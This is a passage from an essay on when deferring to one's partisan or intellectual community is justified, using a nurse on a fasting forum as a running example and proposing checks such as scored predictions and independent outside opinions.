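Even a member who can't tell how well informed the regulars are might defer to them because they share her values. Rini (2017) defends a version of this idea in *Fake News and Partisan Epistemology*, arguing that it isn't always a vice to give more credence to people on one's own political side. Rini reasons that party membership at least roughly reflects a person's values, so people can reasonably treat fellow partisans as more likely to judge well on moral and political questions. Rini extends the argument to news stories because people who pass them on have to judge what is important.

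*How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) adds that people who care only about accuracy may trust their own side more because they infer it is more likely to be right. But members of Suen's two clubs make the same inference whether or not their side is right.

Woodard, in *What's Wrong With Partisan Deference?*, objects that shared values are often the result of joining a side rather than the reason for it. If so, people who defer to their party are letting it choose their values, rather than using it to work out what their own values imply. Woodard cites research on Americans whose party and position on an issue no longer matched. In 53% of cases they changed their position to fit the party, and in only 28% they changed party.

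Deference can also lead people to choose against their own values. In another study that Woodard cites, people usually chose the policy closest to their values when they weren't told which party supported it. When they knew, strong partisans often chose their party's policy even if the other one fit their values better, and their chance of choosing in line with their values fell by more than 30 percentage points. People with mixed feelings about their party didn't make this mistake.

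Woodard accepts that deferring to a group is often fine when people held its values before they joined and defer because of those values. Many people join intellectual communities because of what they already care about, so deference may be easier to justify there than in political parties. Still, the nurse should ask herself whether she cared about living to 100 before she joined the forum or only afterwards.

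Shared values also help only with questions that depend on values. If the regulars feel about hunger as she does, they may be good advisers on whether a few extra years are worth a lot of hunger, but this doesn't make them better judges of whether fasting provides those years. According to Woodard, the philosopher Alex Worsnip makes a similar objection to Rini, that a source that is good at picking out what matters isn't necessarily good at telling what is true.

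Woodard suggests that people should form fewer political opinions, study a few issues properly and hold their other views less firmly. A member of an intellectual community could do the same. The nurse doesn't need a view on everything the forum discusses, and she can say she hasn't looked into sunscreen.

### Checks a member can run

The nurse also can't investigate every belief she picked up from the forum. Joshi's *Socially Motivated Belief and Its Epistemic Discontents* suggests being most suspicious of beliefs that do a person little harm if they are wrong, that the community rewards or punishes people for holding, and that are hard to verify. The belief that doctors are suppressing research on fasting fits all three criteria. The belief that a meal before a night shift prevents tiredness fits none of them, because she would soon notice if it were false and the regulars wouldn't mind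 if she disagreed.

A member can trace where a belief came from to avoid mistaking an old assumption for a discovery. The forum's earliest discussions may show what members thought before they had read any trials. Suppose 30% of the first members believed that fasting slows ageing, compared with 40% of the public, and 65% of those same members believed it after a good trial came out. Trammell's rule would then favour moving towards the forum's view, but it would favour moving away if 90% of the first members had believed it before anyone mentioned a trial.

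A forum may be unanimous only because the people it failed to convince have left, as in Trammell's account of how debates lose their doubters. A member can check this by asking people who left. Many will have left because they were bored or busy, so she should look at who left as well as why. Suppose 8 of the 10 members who could read a clinical trial have left, but only 27 of the other 90. Chance would rarely produce such a large difference. If most of the 8 objected to the same step in the argument, she should examine that step herself.

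Scored predictions protect her against trusting the regulars just because they agree with her. If the forum keeps no scores, she can write down what a few regulars and a few doctors expect from upcoming trials, and check later. Even a clearly better record justifies only a modest preference. Suppose a regular has been right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and a doctor on 60%, their mistakes are unrelated, and they disagree about a new one. With nothing else to go on,

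odds that the regular is right = (0.7 ÷ 0.3) ÷ (0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 1.6 to 1,

which is a credence of 61%.

The forum may also have shown her a biased selection of the evidence. Joshi compares this to drawing eight blue marbles and two red ones from the top of a jar. The draw suggests that the jar is mostly blue, unless someone weighted the red marbles and shook the jar so that they sank. On a forum unfriendly to bad news about fasting, unfavourable trials are likewise harder to find. Worsnip, in *The Obligation to Diversify One's Sources*, argues that people who follow the news should use a variety of sources, and the same advice applies here.

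The nurse can look for the missing evidence by consulting able people who never joined the forum, such as a statistician at her hospital. She should choose them for their qualifications before she knows what they think, or she may choose people who agree with her. She should also show them the forum's best case, so they don't reject it merely because they haven't heard it.

Suppose a member has adopted the regulars' 80% credence in a claim, and three outsiders who are each right about 70% of such questions all tell her it is false. If their errors are independent, her credence should fall to 24%. If they trained together and make the same mistakes, their three opinions count as one, and her credence should fall only to 63%. She would therefore learn more from a statistician, a biologist and a dietitian than from three doctors on the same ward.
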